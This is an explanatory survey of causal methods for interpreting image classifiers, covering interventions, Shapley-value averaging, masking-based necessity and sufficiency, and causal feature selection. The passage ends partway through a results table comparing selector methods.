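# Causal analysis of image classifiers: interventions, causal feature selection and debiased concept explanations

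## What it means for a feature to cause a classifier's prediction

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each label on a list, such as "bicycle", "zebra" or "pneumonia". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the scores through a long chain of arithmetic. Training on a large set of labelled pictures determines the constants in this arithmetic, called the weights. The weights are fixed after training, so the classifier is then a mathematical function, usually written f, that always gives the same scores for the same grid of pixel values.

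Nobody chose the rule that f follows, and good test results do not reveal it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia well on chest X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could guess reasonably well because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. A shortcut is a feature, like this token, that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. Ordinary test pictures cannot expose shortcuts because they come from the same source as the training pictures and contain the same coincidences. In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. It did so easily until they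 moved the shapes to different corners of the picture. Accuracy then dropped to chance level, because the network had learned the shapes' usual positions.

Moving the stars is a small causal experiment. Causal analysis of image classifiers consists of such experiments and statistical methods meant to give the same answer when nobody can run the experiment.

### Saliency maps, concept vectors and concept bottlenecks

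Much of the causal work began as a reaction to explanation methods already in wide use. The oldest is the saliency map, a heat map over the picture. Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman presented the basic version in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), which takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel and colours the pixel brightly where the derivative is large. These maps tend to be noisy. Grad-CAM, a common alternative, works on the feature maps of a late layer, which are coarse grids of numbers that the network computes before the score. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that the method averages the gradient over each feature map to get one weight per map, adds the maps using those weights and keeps the positive part.

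A derivative correctly describes how f responds to a tiny change in one pixel, but it does not determine how f would respond if a whole car were removed from the street. Some saliency maps may not track the network closely either. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reviews evidence that the output of some saliency methods barely responds to the network's weights, and that several methods ranked pixels hardly better than chance on one benchmark. Later work found that the fixed value this benchmark substitutes for deleted pixels can distort the result.

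People usually want to know about things with names. Do stripes matter for "zebra"? Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced, turns this into a calculation on one layer of the network. The analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network, and fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations (the numbers the layer produces). The direction at right angles to the dividing plane is the concept's vector, v. Then, for each zebra picture x, the analyst computes

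S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v,

where a(x) is the layer's activations and h is the rest of the network, from that layer up to the zebra score. S(x) is positive when a small step towards "striped" raises the score. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive, so it counts signs and drops sizes. A random pile of photographs also yields a vector, and Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the fit, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and keep only concepts whose scores differ significantly from 0.5.

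A concept bottleneck model has the explanation built in. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained one network to predict ten clinical variables, such as bone spurs and joint narrowing, from a knee X-ray, and a second, small network to grade arthritis from those ten values alone. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can overwrite that value and get a new grade. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee X-rays. On a task with 200 bird species, the best bottleneck model misclassified 19.9% of pictures, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. A known problem is leakage, in which the predicted concept values carry extra information about the picture that the second network may use instead of the concepts. According to *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), leakage undermines both the meaning of the concepts and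 the effect of overwriting them. Proposed remedies include training the two networks separately and allowing only yes-or-no concept values.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

"Does swelling matter for arthritis?" could be a question about knees, about what changes a classifier's score, or about what can be read from the network's internal values. These questions can have different answers.

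In their knee example, Koh and colleagues imagine that swelling accompanies severe arthritis without causing it, so inducing swelling in a patient would not produce the disease. A model could still use swelling to predict the grade, and overwriting its swelling value would change its output. That experiment validly shows that swelling affects the model's prediction, but not that it causes arthritis. The hospital token is a more obvious case, since a piece of metal does not cause pneumonia. *Position* (Karimi, 2026) likewise distinguishes a causal model of the world from a causal model of the classifier. It treats why most successful applicants are men as a question about the world, and how a network weighs its inputs as a question about the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that results about the classifier can suggest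 hypotheses about the world, but confirming those hypotheses takes evidence from outside the model.

The standard tool for finding information inside a network is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that it may be left over from earlier processing and that later layers may not use it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions between what probes could decode and what affected predictions. It studied object counting in vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and carry one vector, or token, per patch through their layers. In the final layer, probes read the count from the objects' tokens with high accuracy, but replacing those tokens no longer affected the prediction. In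 the middle layers, replacing the objects' tokens flipped predictions even though probes recovered little about the count.

Causal analysis of a classifier studies what changes its output. Reliance here means how much the score changes when a feature changes and everything else stays the same. Keeping everything else the same is the difficult part, and it requires some formal tools.

### Structural causal models and the do-operator

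The formal tools come from statistics. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) uses the standard example of a disease of severity x and a symptom of severity y, linked by y = βx + u, where u stands for everything else that affects the symptom. The equation can be rearranged as x = (y − u)/β, but this is wrong if read causally, because the symptom does not produce the disease. A structural equation therefore has a direction, and the variable on the left gets its value from those on the right. A structural causal model is a set of variables with one such equation for each, and its graph has an arrow into every variable from each of its direct causes. Each missing arrow represents an assumption that one variable does not directly influence another.

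An intervention, do(X = x), deletes the equation for X, puts the constant x in its place and leaves the other equations alone. This is different from looking at the cases where X happened to equal x. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, show the difference with a job-training programme. Let L be a person's motivation, A whether they enrol (1 or 0), and Y whether they find work:

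L = f_L(ε_L), A = f_A(L, ε_A), Y = f_Y(L, A, ε_Y),

with the ε terms standing for unmeasured influences. Motivated people enrol more often and would find work more often anyway. Motivation is a confounder, a common cause of enrolment and employment, and a comparison of those who enrolled with those who did not mixes its influence with that of the course. Under do(A = 1) the middle equation disappears. Everybody enrols, whatever their motivation, and the two groups no longer differ in it. The average causal effect is

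ACE = E[Y | do(A = 1)] − E[Y | do(A = 0)],

where E means the average.

Sometimes an analyst can get this number without running the experiment. If L covers all the common causes, and people at every level of motivation are found both in and out of the programme, the analyst compares like with like at each level and weights the levels by their share of the whole population:

ACE = Σ P(L = l) · (E[Y | A = 1, L = l] − E[Y | A = 0, L = l]).

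The raw comparison goes wrong because it weights the levels by their share among the enrolled when averaging over that group, and by their share among the non-enrolled when averaging over the other. The data cannot show that L is complete. Pearl insists that any causal conclusion from observation alone rests on a causal assumption that the same observations could not have tested.

Classifiers are in one respect much easier to study than people, because a classifier can score the same photograph before and after an edit. We can observe a person's outcome with a treatment or without it, but never both, which Wang and colleagues note is called the fundamental problem of causal inference in statistics. A classifier also won't change its behavior because it is in a trial, as patients may. It is still hard, however, to make the edited photograph.

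### From pixels to output, and from concepts to pixels

How hard depends on the variables one chooses, and researchers use two causal graphs.

In the simpler graph, the only arrows run from each pixel to the classifier's output. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, treat a medical classifier this way, with the pixels as independent causes that jointly determine the output. Panda, Kancheti and Balasubramanian (2021), in *Instance-wise Causal Feature Selection for Model Interpretation*, use square patches instead of pixels and leave out arrows between patches, assuming for simplicity that a pixel depends only on others in its own patch. This assumption is false for photographs, since a car door may run across several patches, but it matters less for interventions because overwriting one patch in a file leaves its neighbours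 unchanged. Intervening is easy with this graph, since one can set a pixel directly and use f to compute the new output. The drawback is that people rarely want to know the effect of a single pixel, and the number of possible pixel combinations is enormous.

The other graph starts with named concepts (a car, a bicycle, night-time), which have arrows to the image, and the image has one arrow to the output. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) write the image as I = g(C₀, C₁, …, C_k, ε), where each C is a concept that is present or absent and g is whatever process generates the image. The classifier's score is f(I), so concepts can affect it only through the image. The concepts may also be correlated with each other through unlisted common causes, such as the kind of street where the photograph was taken.

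Anyone with the network can compute f exactly, but g is the physical process, including the camera, that produces the image. So do(car = 1) is ambiguous until we specify how the car gets into the image. Pasting in a stock photograph of a car is a different g from having a car drive past. The model also assumes that one concept can change while the rest stay fixed, which Goyal and colleagues note may fail when concepts exclude each other.

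### Cars and bicycles

Their motivating example is a classifier for "bicycle", trained on pictures in which cars and bicycles often appear together. They give only a correlation of 0.8, so the other numbers used here to show the arithmetic are invented.

Suppose the classifier outputs 0.9 when there is a bicycle in the picture and 0.1 when there is none, and cars make no difference to it. Bicycles appear in 80% of the images with cars and in 20% of those without. Among images with cars the average score is

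0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74,

and among images without cars it is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

Removing the car from any picture, while keeping the bicycle if there is one, leaves the score unchanged at 0.9 or 0.1. The interventional difference for "car" is therefore 0 in every image and on average. The conditional difference, which is the gap in average score between images that happen to contain a car and images that do not, is 0.48, large enough to look like a strong effect.

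The entire difference of 0.48 comes from the mix of photographs in the collection. It equals the effect of a bicycle (0.8) times the difference in how often bicycles appear in photographs with and without cars (0.6). If bicycles were equally common in both groups, the same classifier would show no difference.

The opposite mistake is also possible. The table is based on the assumption that half of all images contain a car. It includes another made-up classifier, whose score drops by 0.3 whenever a car is present.

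| Image contains | Share of images | Score, cars make no difference | Score, cars lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car and bicycle | 40% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Car only | 10% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bicycle only | 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Neither | 40% | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| **Conditional difference for "car"** | | **0.48** | **0** |
| **Interventional difference for "car"** | | **0** | **−0.3** |

For the classifier in the last column, a car lowers the output by 0.3 every time, but the output averages 0.5 over images both with and without cars. Comparing only the averages would wrongly suggest that the classifier does not rely on cars.

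The motivation trick also works here if the table is complete. Comparing images that have a bicycle with each other, and then images that have none, gives the correct effects. But real photographs do not come with complete tables, and Goyal and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all the confounders between a concept and an image. Holding the pixels themselves constant doesn't help, because then the score is constant too. They prefer to intervene on the picture, or approximate the intervention, and they call the resulting average the causal concept effect.

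Researchers disagree about whether the interventional number is always the right one to use. The dispute is an old one in work on Shapley values, a method that divides a prediction among its input features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recounts that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued that the conditional version mistakes association for causation, while Aas, Jullum and Løland objected that the interventional version tests a model on inputs that never occur. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concluded that neither is right in general and that the choice depends on the application. For measuring reliance, the interventional number seems clearly better, since the conditional number can be 0.48 for a feature the classifier does not respond to. But the objection about inputs still applies, because a street with a grey rectangle where the car used to be is unlike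 anything in the training data, and the score may change because of the rectangle.

Much of the research aims to get around that difficulty. Some groups mask pixels or patches to find which are necessary or sufficient for a prediction, and others edit or generate whole pictures in which one concept changes. Where editing is impractical, researchers use labelled photographs to compute statistical corrections to concept explanations. Others change the activations inside the network instead of the picture.

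## What theory says an intervention on an image can establish

A classifier can score any picture, so researchers can test whether it relies on a feature even if that feature always occurred together with another in the training data. If every bicycle in the training photographs stood next to a car, a researcher could erase the car from one photograph and run the network on the result. In the job-training example, by contrast, if everyone who enrolled was motivated and nobody else was, no statistical adjustment could separate the effect of the course from that of motivation, because there would be no motivated people outside the course to compare with.

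An intervention on an image can be informal. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) recounts that Google's image-labelling service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand "gun", but gave the label "electronic device" in a similar photograph with a light-skinned person. The photographs differed in other ways, so the comparison proved little by itself. But when someone crudely recoloured the dark hand beige, the label for the same object changed to "monocular". Google apologised and revised the service, though it denied any evidence of systemic bias. The recolouring establishes that the altered pixels affected the label, but it does not show that skin colour did, since a crude beige patch also changes texture and edges. Most theoretical disputes about interventions on images concern this kind of inference,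 from altered pixels to a concept such as skin colour.

### Shapley values and the choice of average

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. For a classifier, the players are the features, and the payout is the difference between the output for a particular input, f(x), and the average output. A feature's Shapley value is the change in output when that feature is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the features.

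The difficulty is that a network cannot run on half an input. To get an output v(S) when only the features in a set S are known, one has to average over values for the remaining features, R. There are two common ways to do so:

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

The conditional version averages over real cases that share the known values. The interventional version draws the remaining features from all cases, whether or not they normally occur with the known values.

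*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues for the interventional version using a function that ignores one of its inputs, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. The two features always have the same value, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. For the input x₁ = x₂ = 1, the output is 1 and the average output is ½, which leaves ½ to divide between the two features.

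In the conditional version, learning that x₂ = 1 raises the expected output from ½ to 1, because x₁ must then be 1 too. So x₂ contributes ½ if it comes first. If it comes second, x₁ already determines the output and x₂ adds nothing. The average is ¼, so half of the credit goes to a feature that the function never uses. In the interventional version, fixing x₂ = 1 leaves x₁ at 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the expected output stays at ½. So x₂ contributes 0 in either order, and x₁ gets the full ½.

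The table extends the example to two other functions that give the same outputs whenever x₁ = x₂.

| Function | Conditional credit for x₁ and x₂ | Interventional credit for x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | ¼ and ¼ | ½ and 0 |
| x₂ | ¼ and ¼ | 0 and ½ |
| x₁ · x₂ | ¼ and ¼ | ¼ and ¼ |

The conditional credits are the same in every row because conditional averages use only inputs that occur in the data, and the three functions are identical on those inputs. Only the interventional credits reflect the difference between the functions.

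This can happen even when the correlation is imperfect. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, works through a linear model with two standardised features whose correlation is ρ. If the model gives the first feature a coefficient of 0 and the second a coefficient of β₂, the conditional Shapley value of the first is ρβ₂x₁/2 rather than 0. Rozenfeld shows that this credit arises because, with two features, the conditional values are the average of two sets of values, one computed as if x₁ caused x₂ and the other as if x₂ caused x₁. The explanation therefore treats a correlation as two causal effects, which may not exist.

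The interventional version needs very little causal knowledge. Janzing and colleagues separate the true features of an object, which may cause one another in unknown ways, from the program's inputs, which a researcher can set freely. Setting some inputs, drawing the others from their usual joint distribution and averaging the output gives exactly the interventional average, E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

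The developers of SHAP, a widely used software package for Shapley values, had defined these values with conditional averages and computed interventional ones as a convenient approximation. Other researchers were trying to approximate the conditional averages better. Janzing and colleagues replied that the interventional values were the correct ones, so trying to get closer to the conditional ones was a mistake. They also report experiments on linear models, in which the interventional values came closer to each feature's true contribution. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they define the true contribution as the feature's coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. For a linear model, that is the interventional Shapley value, so the conditional values could not have come closer.

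The best-known reply, *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, describes one task where the interventional version does better and one where the conditional version does. In the first, a model predicts whether borrowers will default, and rejected applicants want to know what to change. Setting an applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values lowered the predicted risk much more when the ranking was interventional. The second task used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response, calculated by adding up the activity of 40 of those genes plus noise. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40. The model was a Lasso regression, which tends to keep a few genes from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional values give some of the credit to the dropped genes.

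The gene task, though, concerns cells, while the loan task concerns the model, so the result is not evidence against interventional values as a measure of reliance. Conditional values can also mislead about the world. In *cc-Shapley* (2026), some associations vanished or reversed once the calculation took the causal structure of the data into account. One reason is collider bias, in which two unrelated causes of the same effect become correlated among cases that share the effect. This can mislead even with two features, and correcting it takes causal knowledge that the data do not contain.

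Conditional values may still be useful for detecting indirect influence. For example, a lender can remove a sensitive attribute from a model's inputs but leave in proxies for it. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a debate in which some researchers want the removed attribute to receive credit and others find such credit paradoxical. As a compromise, *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) splits the conditional value into a direct interventional effect and an indirect effect through dependent features. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) also counts indirect effects, but bases them on causal relations between the features instead of correlations. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the issue a source of controversy.

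### Inputs unlike any real data

The interventional version can depend on the model's outputs for inputs that never occur. The three functions in the table, for example, differ only on the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur. Rozenfeld gives the example of a data set with people's ages and whether they hold a driving licence, from which interventional averaging produces licensed drivers under 16. A trained model returns an output for such a person, but no training example constrained that output, so two models that agree on every real case could disagree about it.

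The oddity of the altered image doesn't matter if the claim is only that this network gives this output for these exact pixel values. But researchers usually want to know how the network treats ordinary photographs, and then the grey rectangle over the car is still a problem.

A more natural fill, such as a plausible piece of street from an image generator, can bring the correlations back. Suppose an analyst hides the bicycle and leaves the car visible. A generator trained on street photographs will often paint a bicycle into the gap, because the two often appear together in its data. It will do so less often if the car is hidden too. The classifier's average score is then higher with the car visible, even if the classifier ignores cars completely. With a perfect generator, averaging over such fills would give exactly the conditional average. Goyal and colleagues hold that explanations of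 a single image mostly escape confounding, but they warn that methods that alter pixels with a model learned from data may be an exception.

A plain fill therefore keeps correlations out of the intervention but produces an unusual input, and a learned fill tends to do the reverse. Rozenfeld regards unusual inputs as a practical problem, caused by sparse data and models that extrapolate badly, and the use of correlations as an error of principle. That seems right, but the practical problem may be the bigger one in any given experiment. Repeating the test with several fills is a partial check. Kelly and Chockler (2025) build this into their definitions in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*. They allow any masking function, including one that lays the tested part of the image over a different photograph, and they define a stricter kind of explanation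 that must hold for every masking function in a chosen set.

### Pixels or concepts as the causal variables

Most tools that explain an image classifier from the outside treat the pixels as causally independent, which means that setting some of them never changes the others. Chockler and Halpern (2024) adopt this assumption in *Explaining Image Classifiers* because it greatly simplifies the calculation, but they think it is generally untrue in practice. For example, if one group of pixels shows a cat's ear, a group below it should show an eye. They call for research that takes the causal structure among pixels into account.

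Two years later, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) defended the assumption outright in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*. They observe that covering some pixels does not change the others, as it would if pixels caused one another. The strong correlations between pixels come from the world that produced the photograph, whereas the classifier works only on the data. They add that a photograph in which something blocks part of the view is still a valid photograph, which partly answers the worry about unrealistic inputs. They make an exception for concept bottleneck models and other models that claim to learn causes. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) makes another for tabular data. Janzing and colleagues would presumably reject the exception for tabular data, since one can overwrite a table cell as freely as a pixel.

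The disagreement mostly disappears once interventions on the image file are distinguished from interventions on the scene. Masking changes the file, so the independence assumption holds for it. Removing the cat before taking the picture would remove both the ear and the eye, but only because the cat accounts for both, not because the ear causes the eye. A masking result therefore does not directly show how the classifier would respond to a different scene.

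Goyal and colleagues accept that the pixels of a given image fully determine the output, which leaves no room for confounding. Confounding arises when people ask about concepts across a whole class of images, as with the cars and bicycles. They also give a harder example, the effect of "male" on a classifier for "doctor". The right intervention would replace each male doctor with a woman in the same clothes and position, but no fixed set of pixels corresponds to this change.

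Sani and colleagues agree that nothing confounds the pixels and the prediction, but they doubt that pixels can explain much. They follow the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that X helps to explain Y if some intervention on X would change Y. Changing a single pixel rarely affects the prediction much. Changing a region may, but the same region of a bird photograph contains both the wing's shape and its pattern, and air around a lung can appear in the same part of an X-ray as fluid around it. Lighting is a property of the entire picture. When Sani and colleagues applied two popular pixel-based tools to classifiers of birds and X-rays, the tools highlighted the bird's body or large parts of the lung, which revealed little because any working classifier should depend on those regions. Sani and colleagues prefer to use named features as variables, and they learn a causal graph over them from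 labelled images and the classifier's predictions.

This is a strong objection to presenting a highlighted region as a full explanation, but a weaker one to pixel interventions themselves. A classifier computes its output from pixels, and it may not use any of the features people have listed. Sani and colleagues themselves call their graph an intentionally coarse approximation. If nobody had thought to label the metal token on the hospital X-rays, an analysis of named findings would miss it, while masking that corner of the scan could expose it. Masking can show which region matters, but finding out whether the classifier relies on a wing's shape or its pattern requires changing one and keeping the other.

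### Necessary and sufficient features

Masking can test a feature by hiding only that feature or by hiding everything else. Kelly and Chockler define both tests with a binary variable for each pixel, which is 1 if the pixel has its original value and 0 if it is masked. A set of pixels is sufficient if the classifier still returns the original label when only those pixels are visible. It is necessary if the label changes when only those pixels are masked. Both definitions also require the set to be minimal, meaning that no smaller subset of it meets the same condition.

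The two tests can give very different answers. Chockler and Halpern describe an election in which any one of three votes is enough to win, and note that a classifier has the same structure if it outputs 1 when any of three pixels is on. Two cues are enough to show the problem. One classifier could return "bicycle" if the picture contains a wheel or a handlebar, while another could require both.

| Visible in the picture | Either cue is enough | Both cues are needed |
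|---|---|---|
| Wheel and handlebar | bicycle | bicycle |
| Wheel only | bicycle | other |
| Handlebar only | bicycle | other |
| Neither | other | other |

When a photograph contains both cues, masking only the wheel or only the handlebar has no effect on the either-cue classifier, because the other cue remains. A researcher who removed features one at a time would conclude that the classifier relies on neither, although each alone is sufficient for the label and masking both removes the label. For the classifier that needs both cues, each cue is necessary and neither is sufficient.

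Shapley values are the same for these two classifiers. Count "bicycle" as 1 and "other" as 0, and start from a picture with both cues masked. With the either-cue classifier, the first cue unmasked contributes 1 and the second contributes 0. With the other classifier, the first contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. Averaged over the two orders, each cue gets ½ in both cases, even in an interventional calculation with no correlation problem.

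Averaging over many pictures does not remove the difficulty. For the either-cue classifier, the average effect of switching the wheel on rather than off equals the share of pictures without a handlebar. If every test picture has a handlebar, the effect is 0, and if half do, it is 0.5. A zero therefore means that the wheel made no difference in those pictures, but the classifier could still use it in others.

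Redundancy of this kind is probably common. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a cat photograph in which the ears and nose, the tail and hind paws, or the front paws and fur might each be enough for the label "cat". They count each pair as an explanation, and criticise a rival definition that would accept only all the pairs together. Finding such alternatives requires masking features in combination, and the number of combinations doubles with every added feature. Tools based on these definitions therefore search for approximate answers.

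Sufficiency tests also have weaknesses. They may mask nearly the whole picture, so the input is often much stranger than in a necessity test. The result also depends on the fill. If the classifier already gives a completely masked image the same label, the minimal sufficient set is empty. Sufficient pixels can also produce the label with very low confidence. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, a network recognised a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6, but the sufficient pixels alone produced the same label with a confidence of only 0.04. Finally, a set that is sufficient on a blank background may not stay sufficient as more of the picture is restored. In another of their examples, a small set of pixels was sufficient for "ladybug", but restoring at most 20 more pixels from the same photograph changed the label to "adolescent newt". The full photograph was again labelled "ladybug".

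Masking is particularly unhelpful when the label means that something is absent. A blank brain scan may well be labelled "no tumour", and covering parts of a healthy scan is unlikely to change its label. Chockler and Halpern note that existing tools cannot explain such outputs, partly because a tumour could be anywhere and there is no obvious way to rank the pixels. Their definition still applies, because it lets an intervention give pixels any value. To test necessity here, a researcher has to look for pixel changes that would switch the label to "tumour", which means adding something to the image instead of covering part of it.

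## Selecting the image patches with the largest causal effect on one prediction

A 28 × 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit divides into 49 patches of 4 × 4 pixels, and there are 211,876 ways to choose four of them. Finding the four that matter most by masking every combination would take that many runs of the classifier for one digit. Instance-wise feature selection avoids this search by training a second network, the selector, to choose an image's patches in a single pass. "Instance-wise" means that the choice differs from image to image.

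### Selectors trained on mutual information

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced the approach with a method called L2X. The user fixes the number of patches, k, and training makes the selected patches X_S as informative as possible about the classifier's output Y. The measure is mutual information,

I(X_S; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X_S),

where the entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label and H(Y | X_S) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the selected patches.

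This calculation needs P(Y | X_S), the probability of each label given the selected patches alone, and a classifier that runs only on whole images cannot supply it. L2X therefore trains a third network, the predictor q, to guess the classifier's label from an image with zeros in place of every unselected patch. For any predictor,

E[log q(Y | X_S)] ≤ E[log P(Y | X_S)],

with equality if q is exactly right. Training the selector and the predictor together to increase the left side therefore raises a floor under the mutual information. Chen and colleagues tried this on a network that distinguishes 3s from 8s. Four selected patches on a blank background were enough for the network to return its original label for 95.8% of the test digits.

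*INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and Schaar) penalizes each selected feature instead of fixing k, so the number of selected features can vary with the image. It trains a selector, a predictor and a baseline network that makes the training signal less noisy.

When a selector and a predictor are trained together, the selector can classify the digit itself, because it receives the whole image, and encode the answer in its choice of pixels. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found that L2X reached 96.0% accuracy on all ten digits with a single selected pixel. One pixel cannot show the shape of a digit, but its position can serve as a code for the predictor. They then trained a separate evaluator on randomly masked digits, where the positions of the visible pixels encode nothing. Given L2X's single pixels, the evaluator was right 11.4% of the time, which is about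 chance. For INVASE, accuracy fell from 93.1% with its own predictor to 50.3% with the evaluator.

Their own method, REAL-X, closes the loophole by also training the predictor on random masks, and its accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%. They had two radiologists rank four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether the visible parts were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. The average rank was 1.08 for REAL-X and 3.57 for L2X.

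The loophole does not explain L2X's 95.8% on 3s and 8s, because that figure comes from the original classifier, which could not have learned a code. But the original classifier was also never trained on mostly blank digits, so its predictions for them may not be very meaningful.

Masks of separate pixels can also be sparse without explaining anything. *From Pixels to Perception* (Vandenhirtz and Vogt, 2025) shows that an evenly spaced mask can hide 80% of an image with little effect on accuracy, yet such a mask leaves the whole object recognisable. The paper's method, P2P, instead selects entire regions that follow the outlines in the picture. It adds regions until the classifier's confidence passes a threshold that the user sets, so an easy image may need only a few. The classifier trains on masked images from the start, so these are familiar inputs. However, P2P can explain only the classifier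 trained with it, not an existing network.

### Relative entropy distance

Mutual information does not measure how much a classifier relies on a patch. Like the conditional difference, it can assign importance to a car for the output "bicycle" even if the classifier ignores cars. Panda and colleagues therefore set out to select the patches with the largest causal effect. They drew on two methods from 2019. Aditya Chattopadhyay and colleagues treated a neural network as a structural causal model and estimated the average causal effect of its inputs on its outputs. In CXPlain, Patrick Schwab and Walter Karlen trained an explainer on the original model's responses to masked inputs.

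Panda and colleagues' causal graph has arrows only from the patches to the output. They measure the strength of a set of arrows by the relative entropy distance, which Dominik Janzing and colleagues proposed in 2013. Suppose the set is s, with patches X_s. One cuts the arrows from these patches to the output and feeds each cut end with random content, drawn independently from the usual distribution of that patch. The distance compares the output's distribution before and after the cut:

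strength(s) = E[log (P(Y | X) / P_cut(Y | X))].

If the patches are statistically independent of each other, the strength equals a conditional mutual information,

I(X_s; Y | X_rest) = H(Y | X_rest) − H(Y | X),

where X_rest stands for all the other patches. This handles the car correctly. For someone who already knows the rest of the photograph, including the bicycle, the car adds nothing about the output, so its strength is 0.

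The equality fails without independence. In the earlier example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, the two inputs always agree. Cutting the arrow from x₁ turns the output into a coin toss, so the relative entropy distance is one bit. But the conditional mutual information is 0 because x₂ determines x₁, so the formula assigns zero strength to the only feature the function uses.

Patches of a photograph are far from independent, since several may show the same object. One can still overwrite a single patch in the file, but the formula requires independence, so it tends to understate the strength of any patch whose content one could guess from its surroundings.

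### Training the selector

H(Y | X) does not depend on which patches the selector chooses, so the selector should maximise H(Y | X_rest) by finding the k patches whose removal leaves the label most uncertain. P(Y | X_rest) is again unknown, so Panda and colleagues approximate it with the output of the original classifier, F, on the image with the selected patches set to zero. Because F is fixed, it cannot learn to infer the label from the selector's choice of patches.

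Choosing a patch is a yes-or-no step, and a network cannot learn through such a step by following gradients. The Gumbel-softmax trick, which L2X also uses, replaces it with a smooth approximation. The selector assigns each patch i a probability p_i. The algorithm adds random noise G_i to the logarithm of p_i and computes

C_i = exp((log p_i + G_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log p_j + G_j)/τ).

At a low temperature τ, nearly all the weight goes to one patch. C then behaves almost like a random draw of a single patch, but it still varies smoothly with the probabilities. L2X makes k such draws and takes each patch's largest value across them.

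Panda and colleagues apply the trick to the patches that stay visible, and the hidden ones form the explanation. Let Z be the resulting mask, with values near 1 for visible patches and near 0 for hidden ones. Training adjusts the selector to minimise

E[Σ_y F_y(X) · log F_y(Z ⊙ X)],

where F_y is the probability of label y and ⊙ multiplies the image by the mask pixel by pixel. The value is low when hiding the patches makes the original label improbable.

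L2X can draw the same patch more than once, which makes little difference when it draws only four. Panda and colleagues, however, have to draw 45 of the 49 patches to hide the other four. If their sampler also allows repeats, 45 draws from equally likely patches would yield only about 30 different ones. Early in training, the classifier would then be missing about 19 patches instead of four.

### Results on digits, clothes and small photographs

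The tests used two classes from each of three datasets: 3s and 8s from MNIST, T-shirts and shoes from Fashion-MNIST, and birds and trucks from CIFAR, which contains 32 × 32 pixel photographs. The classifiers were small convolutional networks with accuracies of 99.74%, 99.9% and 94%, respectively. Panda and colleagues compared their selector with L2X, Grad-CAM and basic saliency maps. For Grad-CAM and the saliency maps, they averaged the map over each patch and selected the patches with the highest averages.

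The first metric, post-hoc accuracy, comes from L2X. It is the share of test images for which the classifier returns its original label when only the selected patches are visible.

| Visible part of the image | Panda and colleagues | L2X | Grad-CAM | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 patches | 95.3% | 94.2% | 80.4% | 86.8% |
| MNIST, 6 patches | 97.6% | 97.0% | 83.2% | 92.3% |
| MNIST, 8 patches | 98.5% | 98.1% | 84.4% | 95.8% |
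| Fashion-MNIST, 4 patches | 91.0% | 88.5% | 58.9% | 55.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 6 patches | 95.6% | 96.3% | 63.6% | 83.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 8 patches | 97.8% | 97.0% | 67.9% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR, 20% of pixels | 60.0% | 51.0% | 58.0% | 55.1% |
| CIFAR, 30% of pixels | 72.0% | 60.0% | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| CIFAR, 40% of pixels | 78.0% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 61.0% |

The second metric, which they call average causal effect, is the mean over test images of

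P(y | selected patches only) − P(y | equally many random patches only).

| Visible part of the image | Panda and colleagues | L2X | Grad-CAM | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
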